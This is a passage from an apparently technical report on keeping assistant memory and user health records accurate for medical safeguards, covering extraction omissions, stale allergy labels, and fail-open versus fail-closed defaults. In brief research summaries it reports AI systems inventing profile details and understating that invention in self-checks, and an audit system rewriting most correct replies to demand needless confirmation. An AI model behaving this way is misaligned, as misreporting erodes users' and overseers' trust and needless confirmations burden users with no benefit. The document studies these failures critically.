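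An extractor should do far better than this, because the tasks were almost impossible to complete without inventing details. One task was to describe a stranger's flat from three facts about their job and hobbies, and 57.8% of the claims in it were over-inference, compared with 27.0% in the gift task. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each point to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. The 41.6% figure is therefore a warning about letting a model build a profile from its own replies, but it isn't an error rate for extraction.

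A small pilot in the same study more closely resembles automatic extraction. Models updated a user's profile over eight rounds of conversation and were told to keep what they had already saved. The number of attributes inferred by GPT-5.5 rose from 18.5 to 125. The pilot had only two fictional users, and the instruction encouraged the profiles to grow, but it shows how quickly guesses can outnumber facts.

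Asking models how much they invent is not a safe way to choose an extractor. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classed 48.7% that way, the highest share. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to be judged as having more (a correlation of −0.60), though with so few models the true correlation could be close to zero. Within a single model, self-checks were moderately good at identifying its worse answers.

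Some inferences, such as a weakened immune system in a user who takes methotrexate, belong in a state record. Sun and colleagues recommend marking each stored item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. A safeguard could then use the first two kinds and ignore the third.

### When the extractor fails silently

If its extraction model is unavailable, NeuSymMS returns an empty list of facts so that the rest of the platform can keep running without memory. Sultan and colleagues call this degrading gracefully, which is a fair description when the missing facts are restaurant preferences. But NeuSymMS returns the same empty list when the extractor works and the user has said nothing worth saving. If the model is down when the user mentions an amoxicillin allergy, the record stays blank. A rule that takes a blank to mean "no allergies" will then let the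 drug through, even months later.

A complete outage is easier to notice than the loss of individual facts, because the output that remains after a partial loss is still valid. The limit of ten facts per turn could drop the eleventh item in a long message about someone's medical history. The confidence threshold removes doubtful candidates, and a strict validator removes malformed ones.

To make these failures visible, the software can save a status for every message along with the facts. The status should distinguish "processed, nothing found" from "not processed", which gives no information about the user. The transcript still exists after an outage, so the software can queue unprocessed messages and run them again. The safeguard should also be able to read the status, because an allergy field that is missing a week of conversation is less reliable than one that is up to date. If the status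 is "processed, nothing found", the extractor noticed no allergies, but the user may still have some.

### Running the extraction again

Repeating the extraction is an obvious way to catch omitted facts. The clearest measurements of how well this works come from documents. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, asked four models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list the sensors, controllers and actuators described in patents. They worded the request in up to four ways and pooled the answers. If each pass missed items independently, recall after *m* passes would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *p* is the recall of a single pass. The third column applies that formula to their first result.

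| Passes | Measured recall | Recall if misses were independent | Precision (share of listed items that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 57% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% | 33% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% | 22% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% | 17% |

The second pass added almost as much as an independent reader would have, but the third and fourth mostly missed the same items again. A second pass is therefore worthwhile, but any number of further passes would probably still miss some items.

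Chen and Fleming attribute most of the fall in precision to different names for the same part, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". Drug names have codes, so an allergy record would have less of this problem. Chen and Fleming also had the models compare each item with the document and vote on it. After four rounds of checks, precision rose to 73.8% but recall fell to 81.4%, so the checks removed some correct items along with the wrong ones.

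Results on conversations are mixed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, tested a more elaborate method on HaluMem. One model drafts the memory while another separately lists the events in the conversation. Software adds any event that has no close match in the draft, then checks each entry against the message it came from. Recall was 81.4%, compared with 42.9% for Mem0, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the whole gain can't be credited to the search for missing events. But *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that gaps in extracted memories persisted with or without a second pass. Its extractor also sometimes missed or reversed negative preferences, which is worrying when "can't take" and "can take" have opposite effects in the record.

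The wording of the second request seems to matter a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked models to score them against the transcript. Models gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something had been left out, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the question or taking votes didn't make the models usable for finding omissions in a single note.

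Having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped, but both versions of this method still missed most omissions. The version that checked each fact separately detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. The version that did everything in one request detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

A state record helps here because its fields list what to look for. The second pass can give the model a specific question, such as "Does any message report a bad reaction to a medicine, by anyone? Quote it," instead of a general one about whether anything is missing. The word "anyone" includes the sister, whose reaction a later step can file correctly. These studies didn't test this approach on passing remarks about allergies, and it can't recover facts that have no field.

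### Quoting the source

NeuSymMS has a field for the text behind each fact, and the field is much more useful if it must contain an exact quotation. Ordinary code can then search the user's messages for the quoted words and reject the entry if they don't appear. The check takes almost no compute, and it keeps out facts that the extractor made up entirely or that only the assistant stated.

An entry can be wrong even when its quotation is real. "Amoxicillin once made my sister's throat close" is in the transcript, so a text search would pass a false entry attributing the reaction to the user. A second model or a person has to compare the quotation with the entry, which is a short and well-defined task. Yang and colleagues include an automatic check of this kind in their method. Sun and colleagues saw encouragingly low error rates when models had to link inferences to evidence, but the task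 changed at the same time, so the links may not be the reason. Quotations don't reveal omissions, because a missing entry has no source to check.

### Reading the value back to the user

A system can check the facts it extracts by asking the user to confirm them. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Form Fill, a system from the company Hippocratic AI that completes forms during phone calls with patients. One component follows the call, works out which question the patient is answering and proposes a value. After the call, another component rereads the whole transcript for missed or conflicting answers. For high-stakes items such as names, phone numbers, dates and medicines, the system reads the value back and saves it only if the patient confirms it.

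Human reviewers checked a random 2.5% of calls in two periods in late 2025. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in the other. About one call in 200 contained an error, and the cause was more often speech recognition or a configuration fault than the extraction itself.

The company measured these figures itself on a complete system, and did not test confirmation separately from the second look at the transcript. The forms consist of scripted questions, so if a patient mentions a drug reaction and the form has no question about reactions, leaving it out doesn't count as an error. Form Fill is therefore good evidence that a system can record answers to direct questions very accurately, but little evidence about how well it records unprompted remarks like the one about amoxicillin.

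Like quotation, confirmation can't catch omissions, because an assistant can't read back something it never extracted. But it is the best of the three remedies for wrong attribution. "You mentioned that amoxicillin made your throat close. Shall I save that as your own reaction?" takes a few seconds to answer, and a user who was talking about their sister will say so. The question should name the person, because a user who hears only "amoxicillin, throat closed" may well confirm the details even if the reaction was their sister's.

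Users asked to confirm every fact would soon tire of it and agree without reading. Zhao and colleagues limit the questions with a confidence score based on how directly the user stated the fact, how specific it is and whether it agrees with earlier entries. When a value scores below 0.6, MOSAIC asks for clarification instead of saving it. A safeguard needs a different threshold for facts about dangers. "I think penicillin gave me a rash once" is vague and may score low, but losing it could be dangerous. The software should save it as unconfirmed while it waits for an answer.

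### Missing a fact or inventing one

Systems that save more tend to miss fewer facts, but they also save more falsehoods. On HaluMem's medium set, MemOS saved 71,793 entries, nearly five for every labelled fact, and kept out fewer than half of the distractors. Memobase saved 17,081 entries and kept out four fifths of the distractors, but missed 85% of the facts it should have found. An extractor that saves almost nothing can also look very accurate. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), whose system reached a recall of 56.7% on the same set, notes that the competing system with the best accuracy missed most of the useful facts.

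MemReader's larger model is at the other extreme, with a recall of 96.6% and only 19.2% of distractors left out. Kang and colleagues mark a low distractor score as good in their results, which reverses HaluMem's definition, so a reader could easily mistake the model's worst result for one of its best. The assistant also got fewer questions right with this model's memory (57.0%) than with MemOS (67.2%), though answers depend on retrieval as well. On the medium set, MOSAIC had higher recall than MemOS and left out more distractors, so better design can improve both. On the long set, MOSAIC's recall rose to 90.7%, but the share of distractors it left out fell to 35.6%.

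*SatIR* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials that deliberately collects too much in its first stage and filters later, because later stages can't recover an omitted mention. The same approach suits a safeguard when it records dangers, but not when it records their absence, because a false "none" lets a dangerous antibiotic through, which is worse than a false allergy blocking a good one. Any mention of a reaction should therefore be enough for a provisional entry, which the assistant confirms with the user at the next suitable moment, but an entry of "none" should require the user's explicit answer.

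## Keeping the record current

An entry can be accurate when the software saves it and wrong a month later. The user may stop a medicine, become pregnant or learn from a test that they were never allergic, while the state record still holds the old value. A stale entry is harder to notice than an empty field because the rule finds a value and returns a verdict as usual.

### Four ways an entry goes out of date

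| What changes | Old entry | What the user says later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user corrects it explicitly | Takes warfarin | "My doctor took me off warfarin last week" | If nobody updates the entry, the rule keeps blocking ibuprofen |
| The user implies a change | Not pregnant | "We're painting the nursery before the baby comes in March" | The rule lets an ACE inhibitor through |
| Another fact undermines it | Ibuprofen is fine for this user's headaches | "I started warfarin on Monday" | An entry that used to be right now supports dangerous advice |
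| Time passes | No fever (Monday) | Nothing | On Thursday, the rule clears loperamide using Monday's temperature |

An explicit correction is the easiest change to handle because the user says which entry is wrong. An implied change has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong. For example, the software might infer a pregnancy from a couple painting a nursery, but they may be adopting. When an entry becomes outdated only because time has passed, no message prompts an update, so the software has to track the date.

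### Allergy labels that outlast the allergy

Doctors can rule out a penicillin allergy with a skin test or a challenge, in which the patient takes a dose under supervision. Somebody should then remove the allergy from the record, but this often doesn't happen. *Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling*, a review, reports that labels stayed in electronic records in up to 51% of cases after testing had ruled the allergy out. That is the worst result in the literature it covers. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review from October 2026, describes a check of 200 challenge notes in which 13 patients had a negative result and an allergy entry still in place, though later reactions may have justified some of those entries. One patient had a positive challenge and no entry, which is a more dangerous error.

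Labels also come back after someone removes them. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, followed 81 patients for 8 to 16 months after a specialist nurse removed their penicillin allergy label. Staff put the label back for 19 of them (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had had a new reaction. In 18 cases the staff member didn't acknowledge that an earlier assessment had found no allergy. The restored label then appeared in a median of 17 further notes per patient. A 2026 study in the October review found that 15 of 88 patients (17%) were wrongly relabelled within a year, even though staff worked from one integrated record system.

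The most likely cause is that patients keep telling people they are allergic. Nurses and medical assistants, who often ask the intake questions, made about nine in ten of the new entries that Monday and colleagues found. A chat assistant's extractor would probably also save the claim if a user with a negative test wrote "I'm allergic to penicillin" out of habit, and nothing would stop it unless the record still contained the test result.

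These allergy labels affect treatment. In research cited by *Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling*, 18% of patients whose tests had ruled out an allergy still received the second-choice antibiotics vancomycin or clindamycin around the time of surgery. *Drug allergy*, another review, links penicillin allergy labels to more hospital admissions, more antibiotic-resistant infections and higher costs. People with labels may be sicker to begin with, so the labels may not cause all of that difference.

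### Discontinued medicines that pharmacies still dispense

The usual problem with medicines is that one copy of the record is current and another isn't. Electronic prescribing software sent new prescriptions to the pharmacy but not orders to stop. Lourenco, Bursua and Groo (2016) describe five patients who received medicines their doctors had discontinued, because the stop order appeared only in the prescriber's own record.

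ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) reports on a study of a large Massachusetts group practice. Doctors there discontinued 83,902 prescriptions for long-term medicines such as blood thinners and diabetes tablets, and pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5%) at least once in the next year. In HealthDay's *Discontinued Meds May Still Get Dispensed*, one of the researchers says that 12% of those refills caused potential harm, from nausea to low blood pressure. That is under 0.2% of all the discontinued prescriptions.

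The pharmacy's list is wrong far more often than these figures suggest. At a Wisconsin health system studied by Chui (2020), only 34% of the medicines that clinics cancelled were also cancelled at the pharmacy. Most patients presumably didn't ask for the refill, so the error didn't reach them. A safeguard isn't protected in this way, because its rules use the outdated list every time they run.

The Wisconsin system then introduced CancelRx, an electronic message that tells the pharmacy's software to stop a prescription. Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, analysed 49,129 discontinued opioids, sedatives and stimulants from the year before and the year after. They counted a discontinuation as successful if it appeared in the pharmacy's record within 72 hours. The success rate jumped by an estimated 77.7 percentage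 points and stayed up for the whole year. That estimate comes from a regression, and adding it to the earlier rate of about 30% would give more than 100%, so the success rates of 92.4% and 93% in two earlier evaluations are a better guide to the new level.

According to AHRQ PSNet (2022), a pilot of CancelRx ended sales of electronically prescribed medicines after they were discontinued, but it also cancelled some prescriptions doctors had meant to keep. Automatic updates can remove correct entries as well as incorrect ones.

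An assistant that keeps several records of the same user has this problem too, and CancelRx has three features worth borrowing. Each cancellation message includes the original prescription's identifier, so the pharmacy's software can find the entry to stop. The clinic's software sends the message unless the prescriber opts out. If the message can't be delivered, clinic staff get a notice and can phone the pharmacy. Somebody also has to handle exceptions. In *CancelRx implementation*, a study of pharmacists at work, the software couldn't find the prescription for 4 of 48 observed messages, and a pharmacist had to match it by hand. This happened, for example, when the prescription had moved to another pharmacy.

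### Whether AI systems notice an implied change

An assistant has to infer changes in a user's circumstances from conversation, because users don't announce that a recorded fact is out of date. If a user mentions that they have broken a leg, for example, the assistant has to work out that they no longer cycle to work. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases.

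The researchers define an implicit conflict with two conditions. First, a new message, combined with ordinary knowledge about the world, implies that a belief supported by an old message is no longer true. Second, no message since the old one has explicitly corrected that belief. In half of the cases, both messages concern the same attribute, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg does with the cycling. They hid each pair of messages in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked three kinds of question.

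| Question | Example after the broken leg | A correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | Says that this has changed |
| False premise | Write a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day | Points out that the user can't ride at present |
| Ordinary request | Suggest a commute for this week | Leaves out cycling |

The table below gives a selection of the scores, averaged over both halves of the benchmark. CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype.

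| System | Direct | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, on GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0, on GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| CUPMEM, on GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

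Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems and usually identified changed facts when asked about them directly, but it accepted a false premise in nearly four out of five cases. This is a safety problem because people often build assumptions into their questions. Someone who asks "Can I take my usual ibuprofen with this cold remedy?" has assumed that ibuprofen is still safe for them.

The memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so comparing their scores with Gemini's isn't fair. Newer models are now available and may do better. A smaller Gemini model judged the replies and might have favoured its own family, but it agreed with human judges on 95.8% of 240 replies and was slightly stricter than they were.

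The researchers also examined where LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, failed. For direct and false-premise questions, its search returned the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. The problem began earlier, when the new evidence arrived. LightMem looked up the three most similar old entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. The old and new entries then remained in memory together, and for direct and false-premise questions the old one usually came first in the search results. Even when the search returned the new evidence, 99.0% of the replies to false-premise questions were wrong.

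### Deciding when the new fact arrives

CUPMEM settles the conflict when it saves the new fact, before anyone asks a question that depends on it. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the changes in the user's situation from the latest conversation.
2. The software gathers old entries that those changes might affect. It takes entries in the same area as the change, entries in other areas that a model expects the change to reach, and a few more from the whole store in case the first two groups missed something.
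3. A model gives each of these entries one of four verdicts: keep, stale, replace or unknown.
4. When the user asks a question, the assistant may rely only on active entries. If the question assumes something that is no longer valid, the system blocks that assumption.

Suppose a user writes, "I started warfarin on Monday." That one message could lead to all four verdicts.

| Old entry | Verdict | Reason |
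|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin made the user's throat close | Keep | Warfarin doesn't affect the allergy |
| Ibuprofen is fine for this user's headaches | Stale | It was true before Monday and is now dangerous to rely on |
| Takes no anticoagulant (a type of blood thinner) | Replace | The new entry is "warfarin, since Monday" |
| Takes low-dose aspirin every day | Unknown | The doctor may have stopped the aspirin, and the message doesn't mention it |

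"Unknown" is the most useful result a safeguard can return. It stops the assistant from relying on the old value, doesn't require the software to guess a new one, and gives the assistant a question to ask.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain on false premises. On ordinary requests it reached only 37.5%, because the small model often failed to use the corrected memory. An external rule would have less of this problem, since it reads an entry's status directly. The same people designed the test and the prototype, though they fixed the prototype's list of categories before evaluating it.

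Some of the benchmark's inferences rest on too little evidence to be used for safety facts. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the expected conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, though they could be on holiday. A system that removed allergies from the record on hints like this would soon remove one the user still has, so when a change is only implied, the system should mark the fact "unknown" and ask the user.

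Memory systems also miss many changes in the HaluMem conversations, which users sometimes state plainly, for example by saying that their health has got worse. Chen and colleagues scored updating separately from extraction on this benchmark. On the medium-length set, Memobase made 5.2% of updates correctly, Supermemory 16.4%, both versions of Mem0 about 25%, Zep 47.3% and MemOS 62.1%. Almost all failures were missed updates, and no system made a wrong update more than 1.2% of the time.

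The main reason is that many of the old facts had never been saved, so the software had nothing to update. The low rate of wrong updates is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because few facts reached the updating step. A state record with fixed fields avoids part of this problem, since the software can write "warfarin" into the medicines field even if it was empty.

### Old and new versions side by side

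A system that keeps every version of a record may not retrieve the newest one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 892 Wikidata facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the test questions, because the old and new statements resemble the question equally well.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the accuracy of a model that answered from the top five results fell from 55.8% to 32.9% after the sorting, while a second model's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. The outdated statement was still among the results, and nothing marked it as old. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly. Dating every entry is therefore a very easy fix, provided that the model can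 see the dates and the dates are right.

Marking old entries as invalid also works, but only if the search uses the marks. In a smaller test on 150 facts, the memory system Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated statements. Its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Using them raised this to 83.3%. A company could make the same mistake with a state record if it marked an allergy as invalid in the database but left it in the profile that the model reads.

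Deleting old versions is also risky. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model edits or deletes stored facts near each new one. The smaller of the two models tested deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the test facts no version was left in the search results. Murshed warns against overwriting where the history matters, because nobody can undo a mistaken merge.

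Most of these methods also did poorly at matching statements about the same thing. One common method's score fell from 85.9% to 51.3% when later statements used a short form of the name. Coded drug names avoid much of this problem.

### When the record changes and the advice doesn't

Even a current record doesn't guarantee current advice. In an August 2026 study, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He point out that a reply can depend on an old fact without mentioning it. For example, a weekend plan can list Seattle parks without stating that the user lives in Seattle. When GPT-5.5 checked the assumptions in draft replies, it found the outdated one for 88% of direct questions and all false-premise questions, but for only 38% of ordinary requests.

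The proposed audit starts from the record. The software lists what has changed about the user, and a model tests whether the draft reply fits each current value. To justify a repair by citing a change, the model must quote both the old and the new statement. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations exist and that the new one is later. On STALE, replies scored 39.5% without an audit, 68.6% with an earlier version and 73.6% with this one.

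The code can confirm where a statement came from and when, but it can't determine whether a new statement replaces an old one. The researchers planted 290 pairs in which the new statement didn't replace the old one, and all 290 passed. For example, a user who writes "I took penicillin as a child" and later "I've had a penicillin rash" has made two correctly dated statements that can both be true.

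Sun and He also measured how often the audit treated a valid fact as outdated. The earlier version did so in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of conversation. The new one did so in 0% to 5% and still caught 87.5% of real changes. However, the full system rewrote 80% of the replies that had nothing wrong with them, mostly to ask the user for needless confirmation. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of them and scored 72.3%, which makes it a much better choice for most products.

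The opposite error is to keep applying a restriction that no longer matters. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user planning a dinner for guests with various diets. The user mentions that Sarah has got over her lactose intolerance and that Tom, who has a shellfish allergy, can't come. Qwen-3-30B acknowledged both changes, then warned that the clam linguine was unsafe for Tom. DeepSeek-V4-Pro updated the guest list correctly.

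The two changes call for different edits. Sarah's entry is out of date, so the software should retire it. Tom is still allergic to shellfish, and deleting his allergy would be dangerous the next time he comes to dinner, so the software should keep it and take him off the guest list. Current models mostly manage this kind of tracking. The nine that the researchers tested passed 87% to 96% of the scenarios in this category. Their overall pass rates were only 42.9% to 59.6%, because they did much worse when a project grew beyond the user's means or a new goal obscured an unresolved problem.

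### Rules that depend on the clock

Some facts go out of date within hours. In one case from *Before You Continue* (2026), a user has an 11:30 appointment to have a tooth removed under sedation, and the assistant has told them to stop drinking clear fluids two hours beforehand. At 10:05 they ask whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier.

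The TASC benchmark has 3,418 inputs about waiting times, deadlines and similar limits. Thirteen models caught an average of 30.5% of the violations, ranging from 0.1% for GPT-4o mini to 84.9% for Claude Opus 5. When asked, the models calculated the elapsed time correctly 92.4% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, they missed 62.1% of the violations where they had calculated the time correctly. Stating the elapsed time in the instructions fixed fewer than half of the misses in that set.

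The models rarely gave needless warnings (1.95% of the permitted cases), so there is room to make them more cautious. When the conversation included no times, they asked for the missing time in only 3.7% of the cases that required it. Other models judged the replies and agreed only moderately with a human annotator on the main set, so small differences between models may mean little.

An external rule suits this problem well. If the record holds the time of the appointment and the two-hour limit, a line of code can compare them with the current time whenever the user mentions drinking. The code needs a timestamp for each message. Timestamps also helped the models, which caught 36.1% of violations when every message had one and 18.6% when they had only the current time and the time of the original event.

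### A maintenance procedure

Every entry should include its source, the date the fact was true, and the date the user last confirmed it. If a user says today that they had a kidney test in 2023, an entry with only today's date would make the result look recent.

The software can then schedule reviews. None of these studies tested review intervals, so the intervals below are based on judgements about how fast each fact can change.

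| Fact | When to check it again |
|---|---|
| Fever and other passing symptoms | In every new conversation where a rule needs them |
| Time of the last dose, meal or procedure | The software recalculates the elapsed time at every check |
| Current medicines | Before advice about a medicine, if the list is more than a month old |
| "Not pregnant" | Before any reply that would be unsafe in pregnancy |
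| "Pregnant" | At the due date, which the entry should include |
| "No known drug allergies" | After the user takes a new medicine, and at least once a year |
| A recorded allergy | No expiry date, and retirement only on evidence |
| A child's age | Never, if the record holds a date of birth |
| A past overdose or suicide attempt | No expiry date |
| "No thoughts of self-harm" | In any later conversation that raises concern |

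In this table, a recorded allergy does not expire automatically, because that would leave the user unprotected without anyone having decided to remove the entry. An entry of "no known drug allergies" needs a time limit because it becomes less reliable with every new medicine the user tries.

Most reviews can wait until a rule uses the fact. Suppose a record contains the entry "no known reaction to antibiotics", dated March, and in November the user asks about a tooth infection. Before naming amoxicillin, the assistant can ask: "In March you told me that no antibiotic had ever given you a reaction. Have you taken any since then, and did you get a rash, swelling or trouble breathing?" Including the old answer and its date lets the user reply quickly, and asking about the months since makes it harder to confirm the old answer without thinking.

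When an entry stops being true, the software should retire it without deleting it. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* describes how hospitals do this after a negative test. They make the allergy inactive and put a note in the allergy section with the date and result. Some also show an alert to anyone who tries to enter the allergy again. The *Hong Kong Drug Allergy Delabelling Initiative (HK-DADI) consensus statements* add that the record should give the drug and dose used in the test. For the amoxicillin user, the result might look like this:

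| Field | Retired entry |
|---|---|
| Original entry | Amoxicillin, throat closed, with the user's words and the date |
| Status | Retired, with the date |
| Reason | Negative supervised challenge, with the drug, dose and date |
| Source | The allergist's letter, which the user uploaded |
| If "penicillin allergy" comes up again | Mention the test and ask whether there has been a new reaction |

The last row addresses the problem that Monday and colleagues found. If the user repeats the old belief, or an out-of-date health record brings the label back, the row provides a reason for the software to request confirmation before reactivating the allergy. Reactivation may be correct because, according to the Hong Kong statements, a negative test doesn't rule out a new allergy in later years. The software should therefore reactivate the entry as soon as a new reaction is reported, and whoever is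 responsible for reviews can settle the details afterwards.

When an entry is retired, every copy of it has to be retired too. The software should send the entry's identifier to each place that holds the fact and report any that doesn't confirm the change.

### Dropping a true allergy or keeping a false one

Whether to keep an allergy on record depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. Dropping a real allergy can kill someone, but keeping a false one can also do harm. Let *p* be the probability that the allergy is real, *D* the harm from dropping a real one and *K* the harm from keeping a false one. Keeping the entry does less expected harm when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or *p* > *K* / (*K* + *D*).

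Suppose *p* is 10%, in line with NHS England's estimate for penicillin labels. If the user's throat once closed and another antibiotic would treat their tooth infection nearly as well, *D* might be 100 times *K*. The threshold is then about 1%, and *p* is above it, so the label should stay. If the only evidence is a vague childhood rash and the user now has a serious infection that penicillin treats much better than the alternatives, *D* might be only four times *K*. The threshold is then 20%, and *p* is below it, so keeping the label is more harmful than removing it.

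The multiples are invented, and an assistant shouldn't mark an allergy inactive because of this calculation. It usually can't estimate *p* well, because *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that 30–50% of allergy labels in health records lack the details needed to judge the risk. But the calculation shows when doing nothing is harmful. For a vague old label, the assistant can keep the entry active, tell the user that many such labels turn out to be wrong, and suggest asking a doctor about a test. In an urgent case, it can tell the user to describe the original reaction to the treating doctor, who may still be able to use penicillin.

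The harm from a false antibiotic allergy label also accumulates. *Beyond delabeling*, a 2026 study of children, notes that a label from early life can influence the choice of antibiotic repeatedly throughout childhood. A false nut allergy label, by contrast, mostly rules out some recipes, so the assistant can leave that entry alone until the user brings a test result.

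## Deciding what the safeguard does when a fact is missing or doubtful

Good questions and regular reviews won't fill every field. Some users don't know whether they have ever reacted to penicillin, and others ignore the question. When a rule needs a field that is empty, the software still has to do something with the draft reply. If the designer doesn't choose what happens, whatever default a programmer happened to write will apply.

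When a fact is missing or doubtful, a safeguard can by default fail open, acting as if the danger were absent, or fail closed, acting as if it were present. The software can also ask the user, add a warning to the reply, or send the case to a person.

### Five options for the tooth infection

Suppose the user with the tooth infection answered "No idea" when the assistant asked about past reactions. The allergy field contains "asked, user doesn't know", and the model's draft names amoxicillin.

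| Option | What the user gets | If they are allergic | If they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (fail-open) | The draft as written | The assistant does nothing to protect them | The standard answer at once |
| Block (fail-closed) | A reply that names no penicillin | The reply doesn't steer them towards the drug | They lose the standard answer and may look for it elsewhere |
| Ask again | A question they can look into, such as whether a parent or pharmacist remembers a reaction | It works if somebody remembers | A delay |
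| Add a warning | The draft, plus advice to tell the dentist that they don't know whether they are allergic to penicillin | It works if they read it and act on it | The standard answer and one extra sentence |
| Send to a person | A wait for a pharmacist or nurse | It works if the reviewer asks good questions | A wait with an untreated infection |

NHS England's figures on penicillin allergy labels imply that at least 3 to 6 people in every 1,000 have a real allergy, not counting people whose allergy nobody has recorded. If 1,000 users whose allergy field is undetermined ask about a tooth infection, a fail-open rule leaves the few who are allergic unprotected, while a fail-closed rule withholds a suitable answer from more than 990 others.

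A severe reaction can kill, so these numbers alone don't justify failing open. They are a reason for the assistant to ask first, since a question takes each user only a few seconds. If the user answers "No idea", a warning is probably enough when the assistant only gives information and the user is in a country where a dentist has to prescribe the antibiotic and will normally ask about allergies. If the assistant could order the drug itself, there might be no dentist to catch the mistake, and it would be safer to block the order or send it to a pharmacist. The right default therefore depends on the action as well as the fact, and a single default for the whole system will be wrong for some rules.

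Many unknown facts don't affect whether a reply is safe to send. The software can check whether one does by running the rule twice, once with the allergy present and once with it absent. If the draft recommends only paracetamol, it passes both times and there is no reason to ask about the allergy. If the draft names amoxicillin, the two results differ, so the software needs that fact.

*Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a commercial service that already returns this kind of result. The service translates a model's reply into logical claims and tests them against a company's written policy. The result "satisfiable" means that the claims hold under some conditions and fail under others, and the service gives an example of each. Under a policy on penicillin, the user would be allergic in one example and not in the other. Another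 result means that the software could translate the text in more than one way. AWS recommends asking the user for clarification in both cases.

The same documentation shows how easily a system can fail open by accident. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's application has to act on them. On two of the service's interfaces, if a developer forgets to tag the text, no check runs and the request succeeds without an error. The only sign is a counter that reads zero. A "valid" result covers only the claims the software could translate. AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid", so a proven claim alongside an untranslated one would come out as valid overall.

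ChatGPT fails closed on the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age and the times of day when they are active. If the estimate is uncertain or the information is incomplete, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers. A misclassified adult can prove their age with a selfie. Failing closed is much easier to accept here because the restricted version still answers most questions and the user can correct the mistake within minutes. Someone who doesn't know whether they are allergic to penicillin can't find out that quickly.

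### A guardrail with rules from clinicians

The most detailed measurements of a fail-closed default come from mental health. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, October 2026) describes a guardrail that checks one user message and one chatbot reply at a time. The research team drafted four rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them.

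| Rule | When it fires | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 (the US crisis line) nor 911 | A message with crisis resources replaces it |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | The software adds a line suggesting one |
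| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | A fallback message replaces it |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | A fallback message replaces it |

The rules use sixteen facts, seven about the message and nine about the reply. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers a question about each fact, all in one call. A text search for "988" and "911" then overrides one of the model's answers. Ordinary code applies the rules to the facts.

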